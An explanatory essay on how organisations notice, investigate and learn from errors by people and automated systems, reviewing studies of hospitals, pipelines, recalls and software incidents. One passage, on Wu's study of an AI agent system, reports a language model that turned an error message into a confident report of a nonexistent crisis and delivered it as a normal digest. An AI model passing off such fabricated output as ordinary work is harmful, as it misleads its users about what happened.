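# How organisations learn from errors made by automated systems and by people

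## What it means for an organisation to learn from an error

Organisational learning is a lasting change in an organisation's procedures, tools or shared knowledge that results from experience, including experience of errors. When a nurse gives the wrong drug, or a bank's software blocks the wrong account, the hospital or bank can put the matter right and carry on as before. It can also find out how the error happened and change the way it works. Researchers in management, medicine and engineering have studied this kind of learning for decades, mostly where people made the errors. Automated systems, meaning software or machines that make or carry out decisions, now do some of the same work as people. Whether organisations learn as well from these systems' errors as from those of their staff is an open question, and answering it requires some agreement about terms.

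### Errors, incidents and near misses

"Error" has no settled definition. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009), from a World Health Organization project to standardise medical vocabulary, cites one survey that found 17 definitions and another review that found 24. It defines an error as failing to carry out a plan as intended or applying a plan that was wrong. Errors are unintended, whereas a deliberate departure from a rule is a violation, which is rarely malicious and can become routine. Safety researchers dispute whether "human error" is a useful category, but the distinction between bad execution and a bad plan is worth keeping, because software that runs exactly as written can still apply a bad plan.

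In an invented case, a benefits office supports people who earn less than £1,000 a month. Under its guidance, clerks add up the wages a claimant received in the calendar month. One claimant earns £900 every four weeks, which averages £975 a month over a year, so she qualifies. In May, however, she is paid on both the 1st and the 29th. The clerk follows the guidance, correctly adds the two payments to get £1,800, and wrongly refuses the claim.

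An incident is an event in which an error caused harm or could have. Runciman and colleagues give the example of a nurse who connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. In their terms, this is a near miss if someone notices before the infusion starts, because nothing reached the patient. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, they call it a "no harm incident". If it is incompatible and the patient dies, the incident is a harmful one. In ordinary usage, "near miss" often means any incident that caused no harm. If a supervisor catches the benefit refusal before the letter goes out, that is a near miss.

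In the OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) use "AI incident" only for events that led to actual harm, and call near misses "AI hazards". An office that used their definition would not count any refusal that a supervisor caught in time. Safety engineers use "hazard" more narrowly, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) does, to mean a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. The office's guidance was a hazard in this sense well before May.

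The wider meaning of "incident" is better for learning, since a near miss can expose the same fault as a disaster while doing far less harm. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes how organisations that run nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids study near misses because the failures they fear most are too rare to learn from directly. These organisations also take a long period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.

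### A person learns, a model changes, an organisation changes

After the appeal, the clerk will probably remember the claimant with two paydays, but this is individual learning, and the office loses it when the clerk leaves. Argote (2011), in *Organizational learning research*, defines organisational learning as a change in the organisation's knowledge that comes with experience. She adds that what a person learns must be kept where colleagues can still reach it after that person has gone, such as in a tool, a routine, a network of contacts, or a shared understanding of who knows what. The new knowledge doesn't have to be correct, so an office that draws the wrong lesson from an error has still learned by this definition.

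*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) makes the same point about work with AI. It describes service technicians and data analysts who examined outliers that an AI tool had flagged in pump systems. The technicians came to understand data analysis better, and the analysts learned about pumps. According to the paper, these insights should also reach the departments that design and manufacture the pumps if the organisation is to benefit fully.

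An organisation can retrain a model without learning from an error, and can learn from one without retraining the model. A trained model is software whose behaviour comes from patterns in data, and retraining means repeating the training with new or corrected data. Argote counts tools among the places where knowledge can reside, so a retrained model can hold an organisational lesson. But the developer may have retrained it for unrelated reasons, and then nobody at the office knows whether the fault has gone. The guidance may also still contain the old instruction, so that the clerks who hear appeals repeat the error by hand. An office can learn a good deal without retraining the model, for instance by requiring a person to read every refusal before it goes out.

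### From noticing an error to resetting trust

Turning an error into a lasting change involves seven steps, most of which have counterparts in the literature. Runciman and colleagues define detection, root cause analysis and actions to reduce risk, while Argote divides organisational learning into creating, retaining and transferring knowledge. Each completed step should leave evidence that an outsider could inspect.

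| Step | What the organisation does | What an outsider could inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Picks out the wrong decision, through a complaint, a check or an alarm | A dated entry in a complaints file or incident log |
| Investigate | Works out what contributed to the error | An account of the causes, with the records behind it |
| Decide who answers | Settles which person or body must explain the error, and put it right or face consequences | A name, an explanation, and any remedy or sanction |
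| Change and check | Alters a procedure, permission, design or model, then tests the result | The old and new versions, and test results from after the change |
| Keep the lesson | Builds it into something that outlasts current staff and software | A procedure, exercise or automatic test still in use long afterwards |
| Share it | Tells people and organisations that had no part in the error | The notice, and what its recipients changed |
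| Reset trust | Decides how far to rely on the person or system from now on | A revised rule on which decisions need review, and the error rates that justify it |

In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order. An office may have to suspend a system on the day of the first complaint, long before it knows the cause, and if a check fails, everyone has to return to the investigation.

An organisation can record a lesson without learning from it. Sillito and Pope (2024), in *Learning From Lessons Learned*, describe software engineers at a large technology company whose configuration change set off a failure that affected millions of users. Their incident report drew the lesson that "configuration is code". The team could not agree on what this meant for the company, but then enthusiastically sketched a tool that would build the lesson into everyone's work. Five years later nobody had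 started on it. In a preliminary analysis of 13 published incident reports, Sillito and Pope found 50 stated lessons, of which 29 came with at least one planned action. Some of the other 21 may have had actions recorded elsewhere, or may have shaped later decisions informally, but an outsider cannot tell. Even a planned action may never be carried out. A changed procedure is better evidence of learning, along with a test that would have failed before the change and passes now.

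### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Organisations can complete all seven steps and still learn something shallow. The usual terms for this come from Argyris and Schön's *Organizational Learning* (1978). Single-loop learning corrects an action without changing the goal or assumption behind it, while double-loop learning also revises the goal or assumption. Argyris's *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982) explains the difference with a thermostat. A thermostat that turns the heat on and off to hold 68 degrees Fahrenheit is doing single-loop learning. It would be doing double-loop learning if it also questioned whether 68 was the right setting.

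The benefits office's single-loop response to the clerk's refusal is quick. A supervisor reverses the decision, pays what the office owes, and tells the clerk to watch for people on four-weekly pay with two paydays in a month. In July a different claimant applies. She earns £230 a week, which averages just under £1,000 a month, but July has five paydays and her wages add up to £1,150. The clerk, who is watching for four-weekly pay, refuses her. This is a recurrence, meaning a later error with the same cause, though it looks different.

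In double-loop learning, the office questions the assumption behind both refusals, which is that the money a person receives in a calendar month measures what they earn in a month. Once the office drops this assumption, clerks ask how often each claimant is paid and convert the wages to a monthly average. The office might also ask why no clerk telephoned either claimant. Levitt and March (1988) argue in *Organizational Learning* that organisations are more likely to keep a routine when it meets a target and less likely when it misses one. If the office's target is decisions per day, a fast wrongful refusal counts as a success, so the target itself needs revising.

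Suppose that software had made the May refusal. The program adds up the wages received in the month, compares the total with £1,000 and issues a letter. The single-loop repair is again an exception for four-weekly pay, and in July the program refuses the weekly-paid claimant just as the clerk did. The double-loop repair still requires someone to question the use of the calendar month. A clerk who looks at two identical payslips four weeks apart might suspect that something is wrong, but a program of this kind won't flag them unless somebody builds in a check, so the people around it have to do the questioning.

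Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that organisations often store what they learn from an incident as one more prohibition or guardrail. To decide how to repair an automated decision, they propose asking instead whether the factors already in it can explain the failure. If they can, moving a threshold may be enough; if not, a factor is missing. No threshold would work here, because raising the limit to £1,900 would admit the claimant from May along with everyone who really earns £1,800 a month. The missing factor is how often the person is paid. Adding it exposes the faulty assumption, though it does not guarantee that the office will re-examine its goals.

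Argyris gives two reasons why double-loop learning is uncommon. First, errors are fairly easy to correct when nobody has to question the objectives or the competence and loyalty of colleagues, but much harder when a person or department will get into trouble. Second, managers far from the work need figures they can compare across many settings, and such figures describe results but not the process behind them. A monthly refusal rate, for example, contains nothing about paydays. Argyris advised a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another and hoped that a new structure and a tighter financial information system would ease the conflict. After a year some errors had gone, but the harder ones were hidden in the new system. The managers who had most opposed discussing their rivalry admitted that it was now less likely to be dealt with. This is a single case told by the consultant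 involved, but the same thing could plausibly happen wherever an organisation buys a system to settle a problem it would rather not discuss.

### Who can correct what

How an office repairs the refusal also depends on the kind of automated system that produced it, and on how control is split between the developer, which builds the system, and the deployer, which puts it to use. (In the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page sets out, the legal term for the developer is "provider".)

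Fixed-rule software executes instructions that people wrote. The EU AI Act does not count such programs as AI systems because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, an AI system infers how to produce its outputs, for instance by learning from data. If a fixed-rule payroll program adds up the month's wages wrongly, someone can find the line responsible and rewrite it. The deployer can correct the rule itself if it owns the code or if the product exposes the rule as a setting. Otherwise it must ask the developer.

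A trained model contains no such line. Suppose the office's model learned from ten years of clerks' decisions, including wrongful refusals. Whoever trains it, usually the developer, can correct those decisions in the data, add pay frequency and train the model again. They must then test whether its other decisions have changed as a result. The deployer normally controls the score at which a claim fails and whether a person looks at the claim first.

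An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as files, databases and web services. It might open the payroll record, work out the income, update the case file and send the letter. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents and includes only those that can work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of their own, change things in their environment and handle vague instructions. An agent has more parts to correct than a model alone, including its instructions, its tools, its permissions and the points at which it must wait for approval, and the deployer can change many of these. If the office found an error, it could that same afternoon withdraw the agent's permission to send refusals.

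HubSpot's Breeze, one product in the index, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates and choosing which actions need approval, but the underlying model comes from OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product, because the platform cannot foresee every use and the deployer cannot inspect how the model behaves. An error may therefore require changes by the model developer, the platform and the deployer, none of which can see the whole system. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a flaw in one of these model families, or a repair to it, can affect many deployers.

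### Three views of the difference

People disagree about whether organisations learn less from automated errors than from human ones. Those who think they do argue that a person who makes a mistake can be questioned, feels the consequences and remembers them, whereas organisations tend to patch a faulty system quickly and think no more about it.

The opposing view is that organisations can learn more from automated errors than from human ones, because one correction reaches every copy of a system. Clerks have to be reminded individually, and some will forget.

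Others think comparing automated and human errors is misleading, since both arise from the same wider system of rules, targets, staffing and tools. Dietterich therefore treats people and AI as one system that has to be reliable as a whole, and *Unsafe at any AUC* traces risk to the system's structure.

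## How well organisations learn from human mistakes

Whether organisations learn less from automated errors depends on how much they learn from human ones, and that record varies widely between industries. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018), a review of the research, reports that the risk of dying in a car accident halved over 25 years and the risk of train accidents fell by 70%. Over a similar period, the estimated risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Part of that increase comes from new definitions and better counting, and other researchers dispute the figures, but Dahlin and colleagues see little or no improvement in hospitals. Falling accident rates don't prove that anyone learned from accidents, since sturdier cars would lower them too.

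Dahlin and colleagues explain such differences by opportunity, motivation and ability. Opportunity means information about past errors and enough time to analyse it. Motivation is the willingness to act on that information, and punitive managers weaken it. Ability is the skill or knowledge needed to work differently. These conditions interact. In one study in the review, hospital doctors in training who had more freedom to plan their own work reduced their errors more. They also spent more time reflecting on errors where the hospital encouraged learning.

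Outcomes can also be a poor guide to whether a procedure was sound. Dahlin and colleagues call a good outcome from a faulty procedure a spurious success, as when a patient is given the wrong blood but it happens to be compatible. In a spurious failure, the staff do everything correctly and the patient dies anyway. Where both are common, a hospital that studies only its bad outcomes will change some sound procedures and keep some dangerous ones. Most statistical research on learning has the same problem, because researchers usually count accidents, product recalls or deaths, which leave records, rather than the errors behind them.

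### Human error on gas pipelines

*Driven to Distraction*, by Park, Lehman and Ramanujam, compares how organisations learn from accidents attributed to human error and from accidents with other causes. It uses the accident reports that US natural gas pipeline operators filed with the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), from 2002 to 2012, and examines how each kind of accident related to an operator's later accidents.

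The data supported all three of the study's hypotheses. The first two were that, after accidents caused by human error, an operator would have fewer accidents of that kind but more from other causes. The third was that operators would learn less from accidents with other causes than from those caused by human error.

Park and colleagues attribute this pattern to organisations' limited attention. People who try to learn from an accident simplify it, and one of the simplest questions is whether somebody made a mistake. If somebody did, the accident attracts a great deal of attention, which leaves less for other risks. Suppose a technician opens the wrong valve. The operator might rewrite the valve procedure, retrain the crews and send supervisors to watch them. Valve errors then become rarer, but those supervisors have less time to read the corrosion surveys.

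Park and colleagues tested this explanation by analysing the text of the accident reports, running simulations and carrying out a supplementary study. People who care more about an accident are likely to write about it differently, so text analysis can show whether attention differs between the two kinds of accident. In a simulation, a researcher can give an imaginary organisation a fixed stock of attention, shift some of it towards human error, and see whether both effects appear. If they do, limited attention is enough to produce the pattern, though something else may have produced it in real companies. Park and colleagues concluded that the combined evidence pointed to attention.

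Whether an operator ends up safer depends on the size of each effect and on how common human error is. The nearest official category is "incorrect operation", in which human error causes an operator's action to have an unintended result. PHMSA does not regard it as a prevalent cause of pipeline failures (*Fact Sheet*, 2014). Blume (2020, *GPA Midstream Fall Technical Conference*) attributes to it about 6% of significant pipeline events and about 8% of the others between 2010 and 2013. At those rates, if an operator had 100 significant accidents, six would result from incorrect operation. Halving that number would prevent three accidents, but a rise of just over 3% in the other 94 would cancel the gain. This is only an illustration, and the study may have defined human error differently.

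The "other causes" in this study are mostly problems such as corrosion and faulty equipment. A study of gas transmission lines by the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, discusses corrosion and failures in the material of pipes or welds. None of these involve AI, so applying the result to automated decisions is an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction. An organisation may well treat a software fault like a corroded pipe, as a technical matter for a specialist to fix, and so learn little from it. But unlike corrosion, a program that wrongly refuses someone's benefits has made a decision about a person, who can complain to a newspaper. Automated errors might then attract as much attention as human ones, or more.

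If the inference holds, a benefits office that had just been embarrassed by a clerk's mistake would pay less attention to its software, and the software could make more errors even though nobody had changed the program. An office could check for this by comparing how often it tests the software before and after a serious human error.

The line between the two kinds of accident is also less clear than recording a single cause suggests. Corrosion can make a pipeline fail, but people decide how often to inspect it. The NTSB investigated three transmission pipeline accidents in five years, which together killed eight people, injured more than 50 and destroyed 41 homes. In all three it found problems with the companies' programmes for keeping pipelines sound and with how regulators oversaw them. Anyone who thinks that both human and automated errors come from the wider system could reasonably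 say that Park and colleagues measured the effects of a label, but the label still matters for learning if it changes what an organisation does next.

### Slips, gaps in knowledge and mixed causes

A study of product recalls draws a different distinction, between slips, where people know what they should do but fail to do it, and gaps in knowledge, where they don't know that they are making a mistake. As Ciciora (2024) describes in *Firms learn more from 'knowledge-gap' failures than mere 'slip-ups,' says study*, Gopesh Anand, Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee and their colleagues examined voluntary recalls by more than 100 publicly traded US makers of drugs and medical devices from 2000 to 2016. They divided the recalls into those related to product design, which mostly came from gaps in knowledge, and those related to the production process, which mostly came from slips.

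The firms learned more from design recalls than from slips, which did not improve their record of preventing later failures. Mukherjee suggests that slips may not prompt firms to change, or that firms may find it harder to stop people from slipping. Patents and spending on research and development helped firms learn more from design recalls, perhaps because a firm that knows more about its products can better work out why one failed.

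This finding can be consistent with the pipeline study, because the two studies categorise errors differently. Pipeline operators apparently reduced human error, while drug and device makers did not reduce slips, which are one form of it. But an accident attributed to human error on a pipeline could involve either a slip or a gap in knowledge, and a design failure is also a human mistake, since an engineer chose the design. The studies also cover different industries and kinds of failure. Together, they give no good reason to think that organisations learn better from an error simply because a person made it.

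The recall study suggests that organisations learn more from an error when it reveals something they did not already know. If a clerk in the benefits office forgets a sound rule, the office has little to discover and has to find a way to make people follow the rule. It can discover more when the rule itself is wrong, as it was when the office judged monthly earnings by the calendar month. Fixed-rule software doesn't forget its instructions, so its errors should more often come from wrong rules. That supports the view that organisations can learn more from automated errors, although the recall study did not examine automated decisions, and the office still has to investigate an error to find out what it reveals.

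Individuals may differ from firms here. Dahlin and colleagues find that experience can reduce slips and simple mistakes more or less automatically, but people have to reflect deliberately to avoid repeating an error caused by not knowing enough. One way to reconcile this with the recalls is that practice helps only the person who practised, and firms keep hiring beginners, who make slips of their own.

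Organisations may also learn more when their failures have varied causes. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and incidents at US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes later had lower accident rates. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that varied causes make an airline search more deeply and broadly than it would if it could simply blame the pilot. The benefit appeared mainly in specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

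This finding complicates the idea that automated systems offer richer lessons because they make so many decisions. If one faulty rule causes a program to wrongly refuse 5,000 claimants, the number may force managers to act, but the refusals after the first add little to their understanding. Fifty clerks who each make a different mistake might expose more weaknesses in the office's procedures, if somebody collects and compares the mistakes. However, airline accidents differ greatly from benefit claims, and a result about one cannot settle what happens in the other.

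### How a regression can show learning where there is none

Statistical studies give a more positive picture than observational ones. Edmondson and Tucker (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, studied nursing care and concluded that hospitals were not learning from the problems and errors their staff met every day. Most of those errors do no harm because someone catches them, and focusing on the few that injure or kill patients may lead hospitals to overlook them. Many errors also go unrecorded because staff fear punishment.

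Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, argue that some of the disagreement may come from a flaw in the statistics. Many researchers use a regression, a method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while holding others fixed. In its standard form, the regression looks like this:

chance of failure now = a + b × (successes so far) + c × (failures so far) + chance variation

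A negative c means that an organisation with more past failures is less likely to fail again. The researcher concludes that the organisation learned from those failures, but the equation can give a negative c even when nobody has learned anything.

A made-up example shows why. A clerk decides 100 claims and gets every tenth one wrong. Her error rate stays at 10%, so she hasn't improved. Between one error and the next, she makes nine correct decisions. During that run, her count of past errors stays the same while her count of correct decisions rises, and the next error comes when the count of correct decisions is at its highest for that run. When a researcher fits the equation to her record, each correct decision therefore appears to raise the chance of an error by about 5.5 percentage points.

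The clerk's correct decisions accumulate through all 100 claims, yet her overall error rate stays flat, so the only other count in the equation, her past errors, has to cancel their effect. Its coefficient is about minus 49 percentage points, the amount needed to offset nine correct decisions. She will get every tenth claim wrong for as long as she works there, but the usual interpretation of this coefficient is that each mistake makes her far less likely to make another.

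Real errors occur at irregular intervals, so Bennett and Snyder also tried random data. They generated sets of 1,000 attempts, each attempt with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. In one set, which contained six failures, the standard regression made each past failure appear to cut the chance of another by 3.1 percentage points, more than the entire 1% risk, and the result was statistically significant. As in the clerk's case, this happens because every run of successes between two failures must end in a failure. Bennett and Snyder call this the induced slope effect.

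A second problem affects the significance test. The test is meant to give a false alarm only 5% of the time, which requires knowing how much an estimate would vary by chance if there were no real effect. The usual calculation of that variation does not apply to a running total, because every chance outcome stays in the total and it drifts further and further from its trend, as a random walk does. Econometricians call this the unit root problem. In Bennett and Snyder's random data, false alarms occurred closer to half the time.

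Their remedy is to count only the failures within a fixed number of recent attempts and leave out the count of successes. They tested this on random data, and the average estimate was correctly zero. They also built data in which each failure among the last five attempts lowered the risk of another by one percentage point, and the method recovered that figure on average.

They then applied both methods to US liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died by the following day, as about 1.1% did. For the standard method, they used 41,704 transplants at 99 centres that had opened in 1989 or later, and ran it once with the real deaths and once with deaths assigned at random. For the revised method, they used about 111,600 transplants at 154 centres and looked at whether the previous patient at the same centre had died.

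| Method | Deaths in the data | Apparent effect of one earlier death on a patient's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Running totals | Assigned at random | 0.35 percentage points lower |
| Running totals | Real | 0.17 percentage points lower |
| Previous transplant only | Real | 0.74 percentage points higher |

Random deaths thus produced about twice as much apparent learning as real ones. With the revised method, the sign reversed, and a patient whose predecessor had died was more likely to die, although the estimate is imprecise and puts the risk between 1% and 2.5%. Bennett and Snyder also looked back over the ten previous transplants and found that deaths in transplants before the most recent one were generally not associated with the current patient's survival.

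This is weak evidence that transplant centres fail to learn, and Bennett and Snyder do not claim that centres fail to learn. The average gap between transplants at a centre was nearly nine days, so ten transplants cover about three months. If a centre took six months to investigate a death and change its procedure, this method would miss the improvement. Two deaths in a row may also share a cause, such as a shortage of experienced staff, which would hide any learning between them. The records are for whole centres, so they cannot show whether an individual surgeon improved.

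The criticism of the standard method is better supported, since anyone can reproduce the flaw with random numbers. According to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, the awards committee called the flaw fundamental and said the method was widely used.

Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study is the only one discussed above that Bennett and Snyder list as having a similar design. It relates an airline's accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures to its past accidents and its age, and age rises with experience much as a count of successes does. The objection therefore applies most strongly to any claim that airlines improved because they had had more accidents. The finding about varied causes depends on a different measure and may still hold, but an airline with more accidents will usually have had more kinds of accident, so this finding is also open to some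 doubt. Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the airline study, and they say the controls in particular studies may reduce the problem.

The objection would apply to the later pipeline and recall studies to the extent that they predict failures from running totals of past failures together with a measure of experience. However, both found that organisations learned less from one kind of failure than from another. A statistical flaw that creates the appearance of learning would tend to do so for both kinds, so it does not easily explain the difference. The difference is therefore more credible than any estimate of how much pipeline operators or drug makers improved overall.

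### A space research centre's own failures

Interviews can show what people do after a failure, though they cannot measure how much an organisation's failure rate has changed. For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre. The department supports about 15 space missions and advises on the quality of software whose failure could endanger them. It resembles the nuclear plants and aircraft carriers that Dietterich cited as organisations that take small failures seriously, so one might expect it to be unusually good at learning.

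All ten engineers said that their organisation had no formal process for reflecting on failures. One explained that they studied problems to fix them, not to learn from them. They reflected on a failure when a senior colleague asked for it or when someone was personally keen, and were more likely to do so if the failure was serious. Some engineers did not distinguish a lesson from a repair. Asked about lessons learned, one said that the lesson would be to fix the issue. Another thought that the team's regular planning meeting might count as a postmortem, the usual software engineering term for a review after a failure.

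Eight of the ten said that writing down lessons was informal and left to the individual, and half said that lessons were not documented at all. The existing notes were scattered across the software issue tracker, meeting minutes, scientific papers and a wiki that most of the engineers barely knew about. The department recorded its faults fairly well but did much less to record why they had happened or what others should do differently.

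In practice the department relied on its most experienced member. Every engineer named him as the person to ask when something went wrong, and they usually knocked on his door. This worked well for junior staff as long as he was in, but the department could lose much of what he knew if he left. He also told the interviewer about two questionnaires, one for reviewing failures and one for applying the lessons when designing new software. None of the other nine interviewees mentioned either. When the interviewer pointed this out, he conceded that people did not use the questionnaires and that he could not make them do so.

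The study has obvious limits. The lead author was an intern at the centre, and two co-authors who worked there suggested whom to interview and were themselves among the ten interviewees. They did not collect or code the data, but they commented on the findings. Any bias from these connections would more probably have favoured the centre, yet the findings are unflattering. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues also drew on five earlier interviews with practitioners in defence, health care, manufacturing and the car industry, who described much the same habits. One of them worked for an employer so short of staff that nobody had time to write documentation. These five were a convenience sample, however, and cannot be taken to represent their industries.

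The case is particularly useful for comparing people with automated systems because the failures occurred in software that people had designed and written, and the same engineers would have to investigate if an automated system made a bad decision. A correction can be applied to every copy of a program, but at this centre engineers on the next project often did not learn the reasoning behind it, even when they worked in the same department.

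All ten engineers had seen the same types of failure recur, sometimes in a different project and sometimes at a different stage of the same one. In one case, a developer fixed a fault without discussing it with the group, and others ran into it again because they had never heard of it. Many of the engineers still believed that good general practice was enough to prevent failures from recurring, so they saw less need for a separate learning process. One gave a better explanation, saying that the team solved each problem only for the scenario in which it had appeared, when it needed a general solution. The benefits office also addressed only the specific case when it told its clerk to watch for four-weekly pay.

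## Noticing an error and finding its causes

An organisation can't learn from an error that nobody notices. Sometimes only the person who made a mistake knows about it, and that person may have good reasons to keep quiet. A program can produce wrong results for weeks while every monitoring screen shows that it is working normally.

### Why better-led hospital units had more errors on record

Amy Edmondson, who later co-wrote the nursing study described above, tested whether well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. In her 1996 paper, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises, she reported that units whose staff thought more highly of the nurse manager's coaching tended to have higher error rates. The rank correlation was 0.74, on a scale where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. She studied eight units in two teaching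 hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, counting errors that harmed a patient or could have.

Edmondson concluded that staff in units with good managers were more willing to report their errors. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with the rate of errors that investigators knew of only because somebody had volunteered them. For errors that also showed up in the charts, the correlation was 0.31, which could easily be chance. If good managers caused more errors, coaching should have correlated strongly with the charted errors too.

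A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey results, observed each unit and ranked all eight by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely followed the error rates, although one unit's position clearly differed. In the most open unit, the manager considered a "nonpunitive environment" essential. In the most authoritarian one, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

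Eight units are too few to measure the size of this effect, and Edmondson acknowledges that her data cannot separate the errors people made from the errors someone detected. Open units may also have made fewer mistakes, but the study can't show it. The study does give managers a reason to distrust a low count, because the units that most need to improve may be the ones that report least. If the benefits office starts punishing clerks for wrongful refusals, the recorded number may fall because clerks have become more careful or because they have stopped admitting them, and the monthly figures will look the same either way.

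Noticing an error also depends on people other than the one who made it. Edmondson's paper opens with a patient who was given lidocaine instead of heparin after heart surgery. An evening nurse noticed the wrong bag more than 24 hours after the patient's admission, by which time at least six professionals had been responsible for the patient's care. Edmondson considers the failure to notice such an error as critical as the error itself.

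### Failures that every test missed

Automated systems usually keep logs, which are running records of what they did, and these don't have the gaps that fear can cause in people's reports. But a log is useful only if somebody has a reason to look at it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a single AI agent system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, yet in every incident all its indicators looked normal for a period while it was failing or had already failed. These periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and noticing a failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

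Wu, who owns the system, discovered about 70% of the failures by reading its output and noticing that something seemed wrong, such as a digest that looked shallow or did not arrive.

One nightly job used a language model to look for themes across several hundred notes. A malformed character in the notes broke a request, and because of a logging fault, the program saved the resulting error message where the content of the notes should have been. The model, which had instructions to find themes, then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at an AI platform, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this kind of failure, in which an error is turned into something that looks like ordinary work, "fail-plausible". A clerk who found error codes in place of a payslip would probably ask for the payslip.

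Wu's procedure for investigating an incident has to be complete before anyone attempts a repair. The investigator reconstructs the timeline, draws the chain of events from the first fault to what the user saw, and explains why the failure happened when it did and not earlier. The investigator also has to identify three layers of cause, which apply to the benefits office as well:

| Layer | What it means | The invented crisis | The refusal in May |
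|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that set off the failure | A malformed character in the notes | Two paydays in one calendar month |
| Amplifier | The flaw in the design that let it spread | Error messages and content shared one channel | A rule that treated a month's receipts as a month's earnings |
| Concealer | Whatever was missing that would have exposed it | No alarm or test reacted | A target that counted fast decisions, right or wrong |

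The trigger is usually the easiest cause to find, but an organisation that fixes nothing else will see the error again. The office made this mistake when it added an exception for four-weekly pay. According to Wu, every recurrence in the 22 incidents followed a repair that dealt only with the trigger.

Logs and checks can themselves be faulty. In the 60-day failure, the operating system was silently blocking a backup. It was also blocking several of Wu's investigative tools, so they returned nothing, and the records listed their results as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the right one. In another incident, 67 checks had been running an empty instruction for months and passing every time. An investigator who finds nothing in a log therefore needs to know whether nothing happened or the tool failed.

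Wu also checked whether the daily audit, as it stood beforehand, could have caught 15 of the incidents. It could not have fully caught any, but would have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem.

The 70% figure makes the tests look worse than they are, because a failure that the tests caught never became silent and so never entered the study. The study also misses failures that are still silent. Wu studied a single system over eight weeks, and used an AI model to help build it, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No independent researcher classified the incidents.

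Wu was also unusually well placed to notice, because someone who reads a digest every day can tell when it looks thin. A claimant who receives one refusal has nothing to compare it with and may assume that the office is right. So an organisation that makes decisions about strangers can't rely on them to detect its errors. It has to read a sample of the decisions itself, much as Wu set aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output purely as a user.

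### Whether "human error" ends an inquiry

After noticing an error, an organisation has to decide how far back to look for its causes. In April 2026 Om Malik, a technology writer and investor, argued that people forgive human errors much more readily than machine errors. One of his examples was Facebook's six-hour outage in 2021, which he traced to a person's mistake and said the public had largely accepted. He cited one study in which people judged AI more harshly for failing because they expected machines to be perfect. In another, customers were angrier about a faulty self-service machine than about an employee's mistake, and empathy reduced their anger only towards the employee.

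Malik also cited research that found people both blame and forgive other people more than they do machines. This fits his argument less well, since it implies that machines escape some of the blame too. All three findings concern how people feel about failures, and people in an organisation can be angry at a machine without investigating it any more thoroughly.

John Allspaw and Courtney Nash, two prominent figures in resilience engineering, which studies how people keep complex systems working, told Malik that he was wrong. Allspaw is a former chief technology officer of Etsy. Nash co-founded an incident research project and says in Google SRE's *Courtney Nash on Complex Systems* that she thinks less about the technology in incidents than about the people and systems. Malik (2026) summarises their objection in *What's wrong in my thinking about Errors?*. They argue that the category of human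 error is itself the problem, because organisations don't forgive human error but use the phrase to close an investigation, and the person they name is often a scapegoat for problems in the wider system.

A reader with experience of investigating mining accidents gave an example that Nash endorsed. After finding that a worker had been injured by putting an arm into a machine with no guard, the reader's investigators still had to ask whether the guard had been damaged, whether people took it off because it made the job too awkward, and whether the company had paid to adapt its equipment.

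Malik accepted much of this criticism but still thought that people feel differently about the two kinds of error. Both claims can be true, because the public may be lenient towards human error, and that leniency may be what makes the phrase "human error" useful to a company that wants to stop asking questions. In his account of the Facebook outage, Malik wrote that a person ran a command that "should have been reviewed first". An investigator would want to know who should have reviewed it and why the system accepted it without a review, which the phrase can leave out.

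Nash and Allspaw also make a factual claim about how organisations behave, but the exchange contains little evidence for it. The pipeline study described earlier only partly supports them, because operators that had an accident caused by human error later had fewer accidents of that kind but more from other causes.

### Accidents in which no component fails

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and three colleagues, makes the fuller case for looking at the wider system. It draws on systems safety, an engineering discipline associated with Nancy Leveson, which treats safety as an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how a system's parts interact and cannot be found by inspecting any one of them. The paper stresses that an accident can happen even when every component met its specification. It also recommends that investigators normally assume operators acted in good faith and made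 the best judgement they could with the information they had.

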